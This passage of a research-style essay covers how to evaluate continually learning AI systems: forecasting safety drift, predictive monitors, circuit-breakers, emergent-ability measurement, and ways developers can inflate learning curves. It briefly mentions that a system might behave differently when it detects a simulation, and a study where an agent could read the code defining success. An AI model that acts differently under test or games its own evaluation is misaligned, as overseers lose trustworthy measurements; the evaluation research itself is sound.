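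They want evaluators to put systems through long simulated interactions and to suspend learning at intervals to measure the profile. The pause is necessary because the system could otherwise learn from the test. An evaluator can copy an assistant's conversation and notes, test the copy, delete it and let the original continue, just as researchers test a copy of a checkpoint.

Suppose evaluators do this with a tutoring assistant that should help pupils with their homework but refuse to do it for them:

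| | At release | After 10 sessions | After 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions answered correctly | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| History questions answered correctly | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Refuses to do the homework | 95% | 90% | 70% |

The average of the three is 80% both at release and after ten sessions, so a single score would show no change. The profile shows that the assistant is getting better at algebra but worse at history, and more willing to do pupils' homework. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn about both kinds of deterioration and think either can result from ordinary use as well as deliberate manipulation.

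Their proposal has two parts, mapping and forecasting. Mapping, which they call landscape characterisation, means finding out which profiles a system can reach and how likely each is. Evaluators would simulate typical and hostile users, and check how easily an attacker could push a well-behaved system into behaving badly. Forecasting means predicting what a system already in use will do next. Developers would train a "predictive monitor" on records from the simulations, each containing a system's state, its subsequent interactions and the resulting profile. A good monitor would also express uncertainty accurately, so that about a fifth of the assistants it gives a 20% chance of becoming unsafe would become unsafe.

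A system might also behave differently if it can detect that it is in a simulation. Pacchiardi and colleagues tell evaluators to watch for this, but it could still make both the map and the forecasts inaccurate.

### Small differences and separate end states

Even with honest behaviour and good simulations, Pacchiardi and colleagues foresee two possible obstacles, which they take from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The first is extreme sensitivity to small differences, as in the weather. If two assistants' states differ by 0.001 on some scale and the difference doubles every session, it will be about 1 after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about three sessions.

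The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, or attractors, and its starting point may determine which one it reaches. For example, an assistant might tend to reread the notes it has used most often. If its early notes favour caution, it keeps rereading them and becomes steadily more cautious, while early notes that favour speed would make it less cautious. Evaluators whose simulated users all begin in a similar way might see only one of these outcomes.

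Simulating more users helps, but rare outcomes are easy to miss. If 1% of users start in a way that leads to a bad end state, 100 simulated users have a 37% chance of including none of them. With a million real users, about 10,000 assistants would reach that state.

A system can have either problem without the other. One clear example is enough to show that a problem exists, but no number of uneventful simulations can rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't yet know how common these problems are in practice, and they mostly propose research rather than report results.

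They respond to the objection that no general-purpose learning system can avoid these two problems. This may be true, they say, but only evidence from testing such systems can settle it. Another objection is that nobody can test AI agents thoroughly before release even now, because users keep combining models with new software. They agree that better methods are needed, and point out that these agents also learn within a session, so following their trajectories should be part of the solution.

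Filters on a system's outputs can block clearly harmful answers, and some argue that they are protection enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep the filters, but note that a filter may miss a new ability or tendency, or detect it too late. For example, each piece of homework the tutoring assistant writes looks harmless, so a filter that checks one answer at a time might never block any of them.

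A harder objection is that mapping is not new. Developers already fine-tune models and attack them before release to find out how badly they could behave. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the aim is similar, but reply that current practice does not use information about how a specific system is being used. This is a good argument for forecasting but a weaker one for mapping, which takes place before anyone has that information.

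The last objection is that researchers can already evaluate continually learning programs by testing them fully after every step. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that this works for a program learning a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general-purpose assistant that learns separately from each user. If a full evaluation took one hour on one computer, testing a million users' assistants once a week would keep about 6,000 computers running constantly.

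Developers could also make systems easier to evaluate. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest learning rules that shrink small differences instead of amplifying them, and automatic "circuit-breakers" that pause or undo learning. A circuit-breaker doesn't rely on long-range forecasts, so it could work even in a system as unpredictable as the weather, if somebody measures the profile often enough to notice a bad change before it does much harm.

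## When does a rising curve show a growing ability?

A rising or falling score can misrepresent how a system's ability is changing. A scoring rule can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, and a test can measure one thing early in training and something else later. Anyone who reads a developmental trajectory assumes that a rising score means the system has improved, and a circuit-breaker that pauses learning when a score falls is useful only if the fall means the system has got worse.

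### Jumps made by the scoring rule

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 2 | 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 19 | 36% |
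| 4 | 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Between the last two checkpoints, accuracy per step rises by 4 percentage points and the share of completed tasks rises by 46. The first checkpoint gets 80% of steps right but would probably score zero on a test of 50 such tasks.

Calculations like this are central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for any ability that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, and four- and five-digit problems required 175 billion. Graphs of these results compare finished models of different sizes rather than stages of one model's training, but a scoring rule can distort both kinds of curve in the same way.

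In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. They retested GPT-3 models on arithmetic and counted the wrong tokens in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. With this scoring, the same answers improved smoothly with model size. When they marked whole answers again but used more test questions, even the small models scored above zero.

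"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives full marks if the model's most probable option is correct, which creates a threshold even when a task has only one step. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 45% to 49%, then 51%, then 55%, its marks are 0, 0, 1 and 1.

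Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced an apparent emergent ability. Their networks recognised single handwritten digits steadily better as they got larger, but seemed to improve suddenly when they had to get a whole group of digits right.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. On six of their tasks, the loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because the smooth loss didn't predict when the score would start to rise. Users need to know when that happens, since a payroll total with one wrong digit is still wrong. The jump in score is real for someone who wants to know when a model can do the payroll, and is misleading only as evidence of when the model began to learn addition.

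### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Researchers now mostly accept that the metric explains some of the jumps. Barez and colleagues say it doesn't explain all of them, because sudden changes also appear in continuous measures during single training runs.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used small Pythia models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size, each from a different random starting point. In one task, a model saw a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and had to continue it. The probability the model assigned to the correct number stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The jump came at a different time in each run and never came in some of the smaller models.

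To test what had changed, the researchers then took the attention patterns of 16 heads (which earlier tokens each head attended to) from the checkpoint after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. So the jump reflected something the model had learned between the two checkpoints, and no choice of metric would have removed it.

If the timing depends on luck, a single run can misrepresent how ability grows with size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of copies of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

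Here is an invented version in which a successful run always scores 80% and a failed one scores zero:

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| Medium | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| Very large | 80% | 64% | 80% |

The average rises evenly, but a developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump somewhere. A smaller model could have learned the ability with better luck, so the jump doesn't show that the ability requires a model of that size. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size for addition, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

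Some curves don't keep rising. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 checkpoints simple arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that copies the pattern outputs 4. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

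The model seems to have switched between doing sums and continuing patterns. It had probably not forgotten how to subtract, because its scores on ten ordinary datasets, including mathematics problems, stayed stable. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so the scoring rule did not cause them. One more training step barely changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that each state lasted for a while. Wen and colleagues think that general methods compete with shallow ones for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which prevail.

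This model would seem to acquire the skill at a different time depending on which checkpoints someone tested, as with the infant who switched 21 times between being able and unable to stand.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) attributes another view to Du and others: abilities depend more on pre-training loss than on model size, and often appear once the loss falls below some threshold. This is compatible with both sides of the dispute, since the threshold might come from the scoring or from something the model has to learn first.

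### Is every ten-point gain the same size?

A smooth curve can also mislead. A rise from 20% to 30% may not represent the same amount of learning as a rise from 80% to 90%, even though the two look equal on a graph.

The simplest model in item response theory, the branch of statistics that test designers use to estimate ability, is the Rasch model. It gives a learner of ability θ the following chance of answering a question of difficulty z:

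P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

Rearranging this gives θ − z = ln(P / (1 − P)), called the log-odds. On this scale, going from 20% to 30% is a gain of 0.54, from 45% to 55% a gain of 0.40, and from 80% to 90% a gain of 0.81.

The choice of scale can change a conclusion about development. In the earlier table of clinical groups, group X scored 10, 30 and 50 at ages five, seven and nine, while typical children scored 20, 40 and 60. If the scores are percentages, X stays ten points behind at every age, but in log-odds the gap shrinks from 0.81 to 0.44 and then 0.41, so X is catching up.

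The Rasch scale isn't automatically the right one. Heckman and Zhou (2022) point out in *Measuring Knowledge and Learning* that any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order is an equally valid test score. We can see from the order who is ahead, but we need a further reason to say by how much.

### Does the test measure the same thing throughout?

The economists Heckman and Zhou had unusually detailed data for studying this problem. In a programme that began in 2015 in Huachi, a poor rural county in China, home visitors spent an hour a week with about 700 very young children and recorded whether each child could do certain tasks. The tasks were grouped into levels, and tasks within a level were nearly identical. At the first level of one cognitive skill, a child only had to make a sound when looking at pictures, while at the 13th she had to name the objects and talk about what they were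 for.

Which children seemed to be learning well depended on how these records were summarized. Children who succeeded quickly at a new level tended to pass more of its tasks overall, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 in size. But quick success was only weakly related to whether a child later slipped back, with correlations of about 0.2 for three of the four skills and none for the fourth. Measurement error may explain some of this weakness, since each record is a single pass or fail.

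The main question was whether a standard test has measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing on the same scale across ages, groups or stages of training. For average scores, this requires

E(score | ability = τ, age a) = E(score | ability = τ, age a′).

Children with the same ability should get the same score on average, whatever their age. Heckman and Zhou grouped children who had passed a similar share of the tasks at a given level, split each group into a younger and an older half, and compared the halves' scores on the Denver test, a common check of early development. In one group, both halves had passed about 51% of the language tasks at level three, but the younger children had joined the programme at about 10 months old and the older ones at about 14.

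The older halves nearly always did better on the Denver test, both overall and on its language questions alone. The researchers concluded that the scores depend on age as well as mastery, and warned against using such tests uncritically to compare children of different ages.

The matching was not perfect. Two children who passed half the tasks at the same level may differ in other things that the Denver test covers, which the older child had more time to learn. If so, it is a mistake to attribute the whole difference in their Denver scores to the skill that the tasks measured.

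Invariance is at least as doubtful across checkpoints. Suppose that a score has a part that depends on ability and a part that doesn't:

score = c + bθ.

If b stays the same but c changes, the difference between two checkpoints is

(c₂ − c₁) + b(θ₂ − θ₁).

*Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, calls an equal b "metric invariance", a weaker condition than full invariance. Metric invariance isn't enough here, because a rise in c looks exactly like a rise in ability. In their measurement roadmap, Truong and colleagues report that one GSM8K question accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". A checkpoint that had only learned to drop the zeros would appear to have improved at mathematics.

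Hu and Frank tested how much such demands matter. They ran 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion weights on pairs of tests of the same ability, one more demanding than the other. For example, a model might have to produce an answer in one test and only prefer it to the alternatives in the other. In three of the four areas they tested, the difference between the two versions was significantly smaller for larger models. (They measured most of these differences in log-odds.)

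The same study then followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten training checkpoints. Performance soon levelled off when it was measured directly from the probability of the next word, but improved for much longer when the model was asked what word was likely to come next. Most of that later improvement was in dealing with the question, not in predicting words.

A less demanding test can also give too much credit. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. Small models slightly preferred right answers to tempting ones, so comparing only those two made them look like careful reasoners. But they preferred strange answers to either.

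These models were from 2024 or earlier, and even then the pattern had exceptions. In Pythia, the difference between the tests hardly changed with model size. Later experiments suggest that task demands are still a problem but not the only one. Zhao and colleagues partly reset a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it on text that included some MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing, while others scored near zero because they didn't produce a valid answer. The near-zero scores reflected a failure to follow the format, not a lack of knowledge that the exam could measure. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities of set answers, and most of their tests still produced large swings.

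### What a model outputs and what it contains

Researchers sometimes try to avoid these demands by looking inside the model. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, the August 2026 study of reasoning problems posed in words or symbols, distinguishes between what a model outputs, what someone can decode from its internal state, and how each changes during training, which people often conflate.

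The model that learned from words spent 13,055 epochs learning to chain three relations. During that stage, it never solved more than three of 40 four-relation problems, and by the end it solved none. It then mastered four-relation problems in eight epochs. The output curve showed no sign of this improvement beforehand, and it doesn't show whether the ability had been developing all along.

A labelling rule chosen in advance classified the flat curve as a gradual climb. The rule relied heavily on the highest point, so one lucky result among 1,643 measurements was enough to produce the wrong label.

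To look inside, the study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict something from a network's internal state. On problems that the model couldn't yet answer, a probe tried to identify the right answer out of 40 before the model gave its own:

| Version of the problems | Trained model | Untrained model | Using answer frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5.6% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
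| Symbols | 10.2% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

The model's state contained a little information about the answer before the answer appeared in the output. There was especially little in the word version, where always favouring the most common answers did almost as well as the probe. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers could test that by altering the internal state, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns.

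The probe's accuracy couldn't be plotted properly over training because the probe used only problems that the model still got wrong, so a problem left the sample as soon as the model learned it. Similarly, in a reading class that children leave once they can read, the average score of those who remain could fall from month to month while every child improves. The study found no fixed set of problems that covered all 40 answers and stayed in the sample, even across two neighbouring checkpoints, so it reported no curve. The experiment used one small network in an artificial world, but the same difficulty would arise in any study that keeps only the questions a learner hasn't yet mastered.

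### When the test changes the learner

Truong and colleagues' roadmap treats ability as something that can change both during a test and between tests. With θ and z as in the Rasch model and y for the learner's answer, they write

θ after a question = L(θ, z, y)

θ after a break = S(θ).

L covers practice, feedback and tiredness. S covers what happens between tests, such as homework, forgetting or further training. Neither affects a frozen model whose memory is wiped after every question, but both can affect children and agents that keep notes.

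Learning during a test session is hard to separate from learning between sessions. If a pupil gets 60% right in one session and 75% in the next, she may have learned from the first session's feedback or from her homework. To separate the two, an evaluator could begin and end each session with a few questions that come without feedback. If the pupil scores 50% on these at the start of the first session, 60% at its end and 70% at the start of the second, about ten points came from the session and ten from the days in between. Evaluators can also vary the length of sessions and breaks, or assume that ability changes smoothly between sessions. That assumption is risky for AI systems, since a new version can be abruptly better or worse.

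Accuracy is also hard to interpret when a test adapts to the learner. If a tutoring program gives a pupil easier questions over the year, her accuracy can rise from 60% to 80% with no change in ability. In the Rasch model, this happens when the average question becomes about one logit easier. Anyone judging the program by its own records could mistake this rise for the effect of excellent tutoring.

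The roadmap's best illustration uses safety tests of four versions of GPT-3.5. The last column assumes a question of difficulty zero and comes from the Rasch formula:

| Version | Estimated θ | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | −0.63 | 35% |
| March 2023 | 0.79 | 69% |
| June 2023 | 0.99 | 73% |
| November 2023 | 0.02 | 51% |

A company that tested the model only once, in June, would have missed the decline. However, the roadmap elsewhere sets safety testing aside because the right answer to a safety question can depend on values and context. The example is stronger evidence that such declines can be tracked than that θ captures everything people mean by safety.

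Much of the roadmap is a plan for research. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out the general conditions under which L and S can be told apart.

### Making curves easier to trust

A researcher who sees a jump can first score the same answers another way, for example by counting correct steps as well as completed tasks. If the jump remains, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests also checking different subsets of the questions, different prompts and the mechanism inside the model.

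Repeating the training run shows whether the timing was luck, though even ten runs give only a rough answer. If half of all runs learn a skill, the share that learn it in a sample of ten has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford even two runs, but they could at least avoid claiming that an ability requires a particular model size or amount of training when they have seen it appear only once.

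Error bars on each point matter too. In a simulation in the roadmap, spreading a fixed number of questions over more occasions showed the timing of changes better but made each estimate less precise. With a score near 50%, splitting 1,000 questions across 4 checkpoints gives a standard error of about 3 points, while splitting them across 40 gives about 10. Error bars based on the number of questions also leave out variation from the prompt, the order of the questions and the grader. Truong and colleagues recommend varying all of these systematically to measure how much each contributes, and knew of no such study of an AI benchmark.

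When a test has to change over time, evaluators can keep some anchor items, questions that appear in every version. Suppose an assistant scores 60% on a test of 1,000 questions and 75% on a later version, and the two versions share 300 questions. If it gets 60% of the shared questions right both times, the new questions are probably easier. If it rises to 75% on the shared questions as well, it has either improved or seen them before.

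To distinguish these, evaluators can look for individual questions that have become much easier than others that used to be similarly difficult. When a question's difficulty differs between groups of equal ability, test designers call it differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests for this in translated benchmarks by measuring whether a question is harder or easier in one language after allowing for that language's overall difficulty. The same test would work across checkpoints, where a question that suddenly becomes easy may have appeared in the latest training data.

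To judge how much a ten-point gain is worth, Heckman and Zhou tie scores to outcomes that people already care about, such as education or wages. For an AI model, the outcome might be the share of real jobs it completes to a professional standard. They add that different outcomes can produce different patterns of development, so a skill might seem to grow fastest at one age when judged by later schooling and at another when judged by later pay.

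## Can a trajectory become a target too?

Error bars and anchor items help when a curve is accidentally misleading, but they help less when a developer wants the curve to look good. Schlangen hoped that the developmental trajectory could be the real benchmark, with the tasks serving only as measures. But a company whose customers compare learning curves has as much reason to improve its curve as other companies have to improve their scores.

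System Q from the earlier comparison improved from 30% to 65% over five sessions, a gain of 35 points. If its developer gave it vague instructions for the first session, it might score 20% in that session. The gain would then rise to 45 points, although Q would end up no better. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement doesn't solve the problem, because that figure would also rise, from 50% to 56%.

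The developer could also let Q practise on similar tasks beforehand, so that it reaches 60% sooner and seems to learn faster. All these figures are invented:

| Version of Q | Score in each session (%) | Gain | Sessions to reach 60% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30, 45, 55, 62, 65 | 35 | 4 | 51.4 |
| Weaker start | 20, 45, 55, 62, 65 | 45 | 4 | 49.4 |
| Prior practice | 50, 62, 64, 65, 65 | 15 | 2 | 61.2 |
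| Both | 20, 62, 64, 65, 65 | 45 | 2 | 55.2 |

Used alone, a weaker start lowers the average, and prior practice lowers the gain. But a developer who uses both tricks beats the original on all three measures with the same final score.

Prior practice isn't dishonest in itself, and it would benefit a customer with exactly those tasks. But it misleads a customer who wants to know how quickly Q would learn something unfamiliar.

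### BabyLM and repeated reading

People can also undermine a test's developmental purpose without tricks, just by trying to win. BabyLM limited how much text teams could use, but at first it didn't limit how many times a model could go through it. After the first contest, Warstadt and colleagues noted that many of the most successful entries had used a lot of computing power by making many passes through the text. A year later, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that entries trained with more computing power tended to score higher.

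The organisers originally justified unlimited passes by pointing out that people can return to what they remember hearing. Bazin and colleagues object that this is a substantial assumption about how children learn grammar, and that the organisers gave no evidence for it. By 2025, the organisers had changed their minds. Charpentier and colleagues wrote that tens or hundreds of exposures to every sentence were developmentally implausible and favoured research groups with more computers. The new training limit, counting repeats, was 100 million words in the Strict-Small track and a billion in the other tracks, which meant ten passes for most teams.

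In that year's contest, the link between computing power and scores was much weaker. Charpentier and colleagues found a positive correlation only in the track where models learned by interacting with a teacher model. The limit may have caused the change, but there were only 32 models, and they differed in many other ways.

Ten passes are still more than the one a child gets. The organisers also chose not to limit computing power, partly because the entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain does. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that this makes the contest a good place to test methods that use more computation on the same words, such as running each word through the same layers several times.

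Teams didn't have to use childlike text either. According to Bazin and colleagues, only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text was speech to children, and two thirds came from collections of educational web pages and AI-generated text. The model that won the 2025 prize for language tasks in the Strict-Small track used no speech to children at all. These choices were sensible for training a good model on little text, which is one of BabyLM's aims, but they make the models less useful for its other aim, understanding how children learn.

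BabyLM's word-learning test, which compares the order in which models and children acquire words, has moved closer to being a target. In 2025, the organisers kept it secret until two weeks before the deadline. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* lists it among the 2026 tests, and the only test it marks as hidden is a different one. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, the word-learning test is now one of two measures averaged into the human-likeness score. If the two count equally, a change of 80 points in the word-learning score moves that average by 40.

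Changes of that size have happened for reasons unrelated to learning. Padovani and colleagues trace their models' strange scores to the step that fits a curve to each word's surprisal. With too few data points, this step produced correlations that were either zero or strongly negative. A team that trained several models and entered the one with the best word-learning score might therefore be choosing a model whose curves happened to fit well.

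Other tests of human-likeness can distort the results too. One compares how models and people turn made-up adjectives such as "cormasive" into nouns. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025), a report by a participating team, describes a model that scored 41.9 overall, against 38.2 for the organisers' baseline. Its lead came mainly from this test, and it did badly on most of the others. Another of the team's models scored even higher overall after a mistake disrupted its training.

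### A child-like profile on request

BabyLM's models at least have to learn something before anyone compares them with children. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aimed to make models that were already trained behave like children of a chosen age, which could be useful in a tutoring program. They built ten browser-based tests modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard intelligence test, and gave them to agents meant to act like 7-, 10-, 13- or 16-year-olds.

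In one condition, the researchers only told the agent its target age. In the other, they added explicit constraints, which they had derived from recordings and writing by people aged 6 to 17. A young target age came with a simpler vocabulary, fewer steps of reasoning and a restricted memory for earlier pages. The results for GPT-5.4, as a share of the maximum score, were:

| Target age | Age only | With constraints |
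|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 13 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The constraints raised the rank correlation between target age and score from −0.40 to 1.00, and the gap between the scores at 16 and at 7 from −0.01 to 0.09. A rank correlation of 1.00 requires only that the four scores rise in order, and the first rise was only from 0.41 to 0.42. However, the constrained scores of three other commercial models also never fell as the target age rose. Two smaller models with downloadable weights showed only slight increases.

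The agents resembled children much less than their total scores suggest. Shen and colleagues also compared each agent with children of its target age, on a scale where 100 is average and 15 points is one standard deviation. With constraints and a target age of 16, GPT-5.4 scored 101 overall, but about 139 for verbal ability, 167 for memory, and 52 for both visual reasoning and processing speed.

The constraints also worked much better on vocabulary than on memory. GPT-5.4's vocabulary score rose from 0.47 at the youngest target age to 0.81 at the oldest, but it repeated strings of digits perfectly at every age. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that current agents mainly imitate children's surface features while keeping adult-level abilities.

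Even a perfect imitation would not be evidence of development, because a system that isn't developing can produce a child-like profile, even one that improves with age. The agent's weights were the same at every target age, and it learned nothing between one age and the next. The researchers had also adjusted the strength of the constraints on separate data to bring the results closer to children's norms, so those norms were a target from the beginning. This is reasonable if the goal is a simulated seven-year-old for trainee teachers to practise on.

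### When a test changes what people mean by learning

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that many tests of learning have this weakness because they measure the result but not how the system reached it. It also makes a more ambitious claim about what happens when a field relies on such tests for a long time.

Goodhart's law, as Kalaitzidis interprets it, assumes that an ability stays the same while the score drifts away from it. In what Kalaitzidis calls circularity, the test gradually changes what people mean by the ability. Suppose researchers say a machine "learns a language" if it can pick one up by talking to people, and then adopt a test made up of grammar questions. If machines get better at the questions but still can't hold a conversation, that is Goodhart's law, and anyone can see the gap. But if researchers slowly came to use "learns a language" to mean doing well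 on the questions, and built only machines that do, nobody would be looking for the gap, even though it would still exist.

Kalaitzidis gives no data on how often this happens. People who use AI systems have their own ideas of what an ability is, which makes it less likely that a test will completely replace those ideas. Epoch AI's staff already knew what good work looked like, so they could see that one model did better work than another with nearly equal benchmark results. Circularity seems more plausible for an ability like autonomous learning, where few people have a clear idea of success apart from the tests.

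To detect the problem early, Kalaitzidis proposes a four-step audit and tries it on Dupoux and colleagues' proposal for machines that learn without engineers. The auditor first states the claimed ability, here learning from the world without people running the training. Second, the auditor identifies the theories of learning behind the claim. One is cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, in which a system learns by acting, seeing what happens and correcting its errors. Third, the auditor works out what the machine would need if that theory were right, such as a way for the world's responses to change its behaviour as it acts. Finally, the auditor checks whether the proposed tests could distinguish a machine that has this from one that doesn't.

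A test fails the audit if a machine without the required mechanism can pass it, or if the test can't single out a machine that has the mechanism. Kalaitzidis names five ways to fail. The examples, about a test that counts how many games an agent needs to learn a new video game, are invented:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy substitution | The test measures success at a task instead of the ability | The exit is always on the right, so the agent wins by running right |
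| Architectural indistinguishability | The result is the same for a design that lacks a necessary part | An agent that can't use feedback needs as few games as one that can |
| Context blindness | The test never changes the setting | Every game has the same controls and the same kind of goal |
| Criterion leakage | People take equal results as proof of equal processes | An agent matches a person's 20 games because it has practised on thousands of similar ones |
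| Approximation ceiling | The test stays within conditions the system was built for | The agent would fail if the rules changed halfway, but they never do |

The categories overlap a good deal. Proxy substitution, architectural indistinguishability and criterion leakage all describe different processes that earn the same result.

Kalaitzidis applies this complaint to both measures that Dupoux and colleagues suggest for comparing machines with people, trials to criterion and hours of exposure to a language. Each is meant to measure learning but reduces its history to one number. If two agents both need 20 games, they get the same score even if one corrected its mistakes while the other recognised a familiar kind of game. A machine might match a child's hours of exposure by picking up statistical patterns from recordings, without taking part in any conversation.

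Dupoux and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, so any answer on their behalf has to be reconstructed from their paper. They could say that Kalaitzidis holds them to theories they never promised to follow. They mention several traditions in the study of learning but say they lack the space to review them, and they don't propose to reproduce the full complexity of living things. They claim that a machine should choose its own data, switch between ways of learning, and adapt without engineers. Someone who buys a household robot wants it to learn the layout of a new kitchen quickly, and has no reason to mind if it learns differently from a person. They could add that one of their unit tests would examine how well the machine switches between ways of learning.

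This is a good answer to the demand that a machine satisfy every theory of learning, but a weaker one to the problem of prior practice. If an agent learns a game in 20 attempts because engineers trained it on thousands of similar games, it depends on engineers in the way Dupoux and colleagues want to avoid, and the number of attempts doesn't show that dependence. Testing for autonomous learning as they define it therefore requires more than counting attempts.

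### Would disrupting the feedback settle it?

Kalaitzidis suggests interfering with the feedback a system gets and seeing whether its learning changes. For example, if an agent improved from 30% to 80% over 20 games, researchers could reset it and have it play again with rewards from somebody else's games. If it still reached 80%, it couldn't have been learning much from the rewards, but if it stayed near 30%, the rewards must have mattered.

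The experiment would answer a narrow question well, but it would not settle the dispute. Kalaitzidis treats sensitivity to disruption as necessary but not sufficient evidence of learning from feedback. System B, the part of Dupoux and colleagues' design that learns from action, would probably show this sensitivity, because a machine that learns from rewards learns badly when the rewards are wrong. Yet Kalaitzidis doesn't think System B truly learns from feedback in the cybernetic sense.

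Today's coding agents would probably pass the test too, because hiding their error messages would make them worse at fixing programs. Kalaitzidis writes that a system with fixed weights and no recurrence "cannot instantiate real-time feedback coupling". Many of these agents run on models whose weights don't change while they work, so either they are learning from feedback after all or the test can't detect the mechanism Kalaitzidis has in mind.

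Other proposed tests would help account for prior practice. Researchers could vary the task and the setting in ways that training could not have covered, or compare a machine that chooses its own data with one whose data people choose. If both learned equally well, the first machine's choices would not be adding much.

No experiment on a single machine could settle the whole disagreement. Kalaitzidis says that some of the theories in question deny that an individual can carry competence from one setting to another. A researcher who accepts such a theory should object to the idea of an autonomous learner, whatever the test.

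The audit also needs testing. Kalaitzidis says it produces candidate tests that have not yet been validated, and that people should reject it if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well. Researchers can make that comparison without resolving the philosophical argument. Kalaitzidis would run some of the new tests in large open-ended video games, but accepts that the games could also become targets once their tasks and scoring became fixed.

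### Making a trajectory harder to aim at

Several of the obvious safeguards work just as well for an ordinary benchmark. One is to use many tasks. If a developer prepares a system for one of 20 tasks and raises its gain on that task by 40 points, the average gain rises by only 2. The same arithmetic applies to a final score. In both cases, the protection is weaker if the tasks are so alike that practice on one helps with all of them.

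Fresh tasks protect both kinds of test against memorised answers. BabyLM's organisers release some of their tests shortly before the deadline, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* gives the purpose as checking whether models generalise beyond the published tests. But a developer can still practise on tasks of the same kind, which is how Q reached 60% in two sessions instead of four.

Unannounced timing protects a trajectory more than it protects an ordinary benchmark score. Suppose an evaluator follows a system for 100 sessions and takes its starting score from one of the first 20, chosen at random. A developer who wanted a low starting score would have to keep the system weak for 20 sessions instead of one, and customers would be more likely to notice. An ordinary benchmark has no starting score to lower, though surprise tests can still make it harder to submit a specially prepared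 version. BabyLM's checkpoint schedule is known in advance, but because it is fixed, teams can't choose the checkpoints that make their curve look best.

Evaluators can also keep frozen copies of a system from each stage and retest them if a result looks suspicious. If the first copy of Q scores 30% with clear instructions, the evaluator knows that 10 points of its 45-point gain came from the vague instructions used earlier. The earlier copies are useful only for measuring change, since evaluators can recheck an ordinary benchmark with a copy of the final version.

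The tests of continual learning compare a system with a copy whose memory is repeatedly wiped. This comparison would expose a weak start that affected only the first session, but not a system built to do badly whenever its notes are empty. The wiped copy of such a system would do badly every time, and the difference between the two would look like learning.

The last safeguard is to hide the results and scoring rules from whoever or whatever is trying to improve. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, tested part of this with a simulated two-armed robot. One AI agent wrote programs to control the robot. After each round of attempts, a second agent revised a library of skills and notes for the first. In one version, the second agent learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. In the other, it could also see partial scores and read the code that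 defined success.

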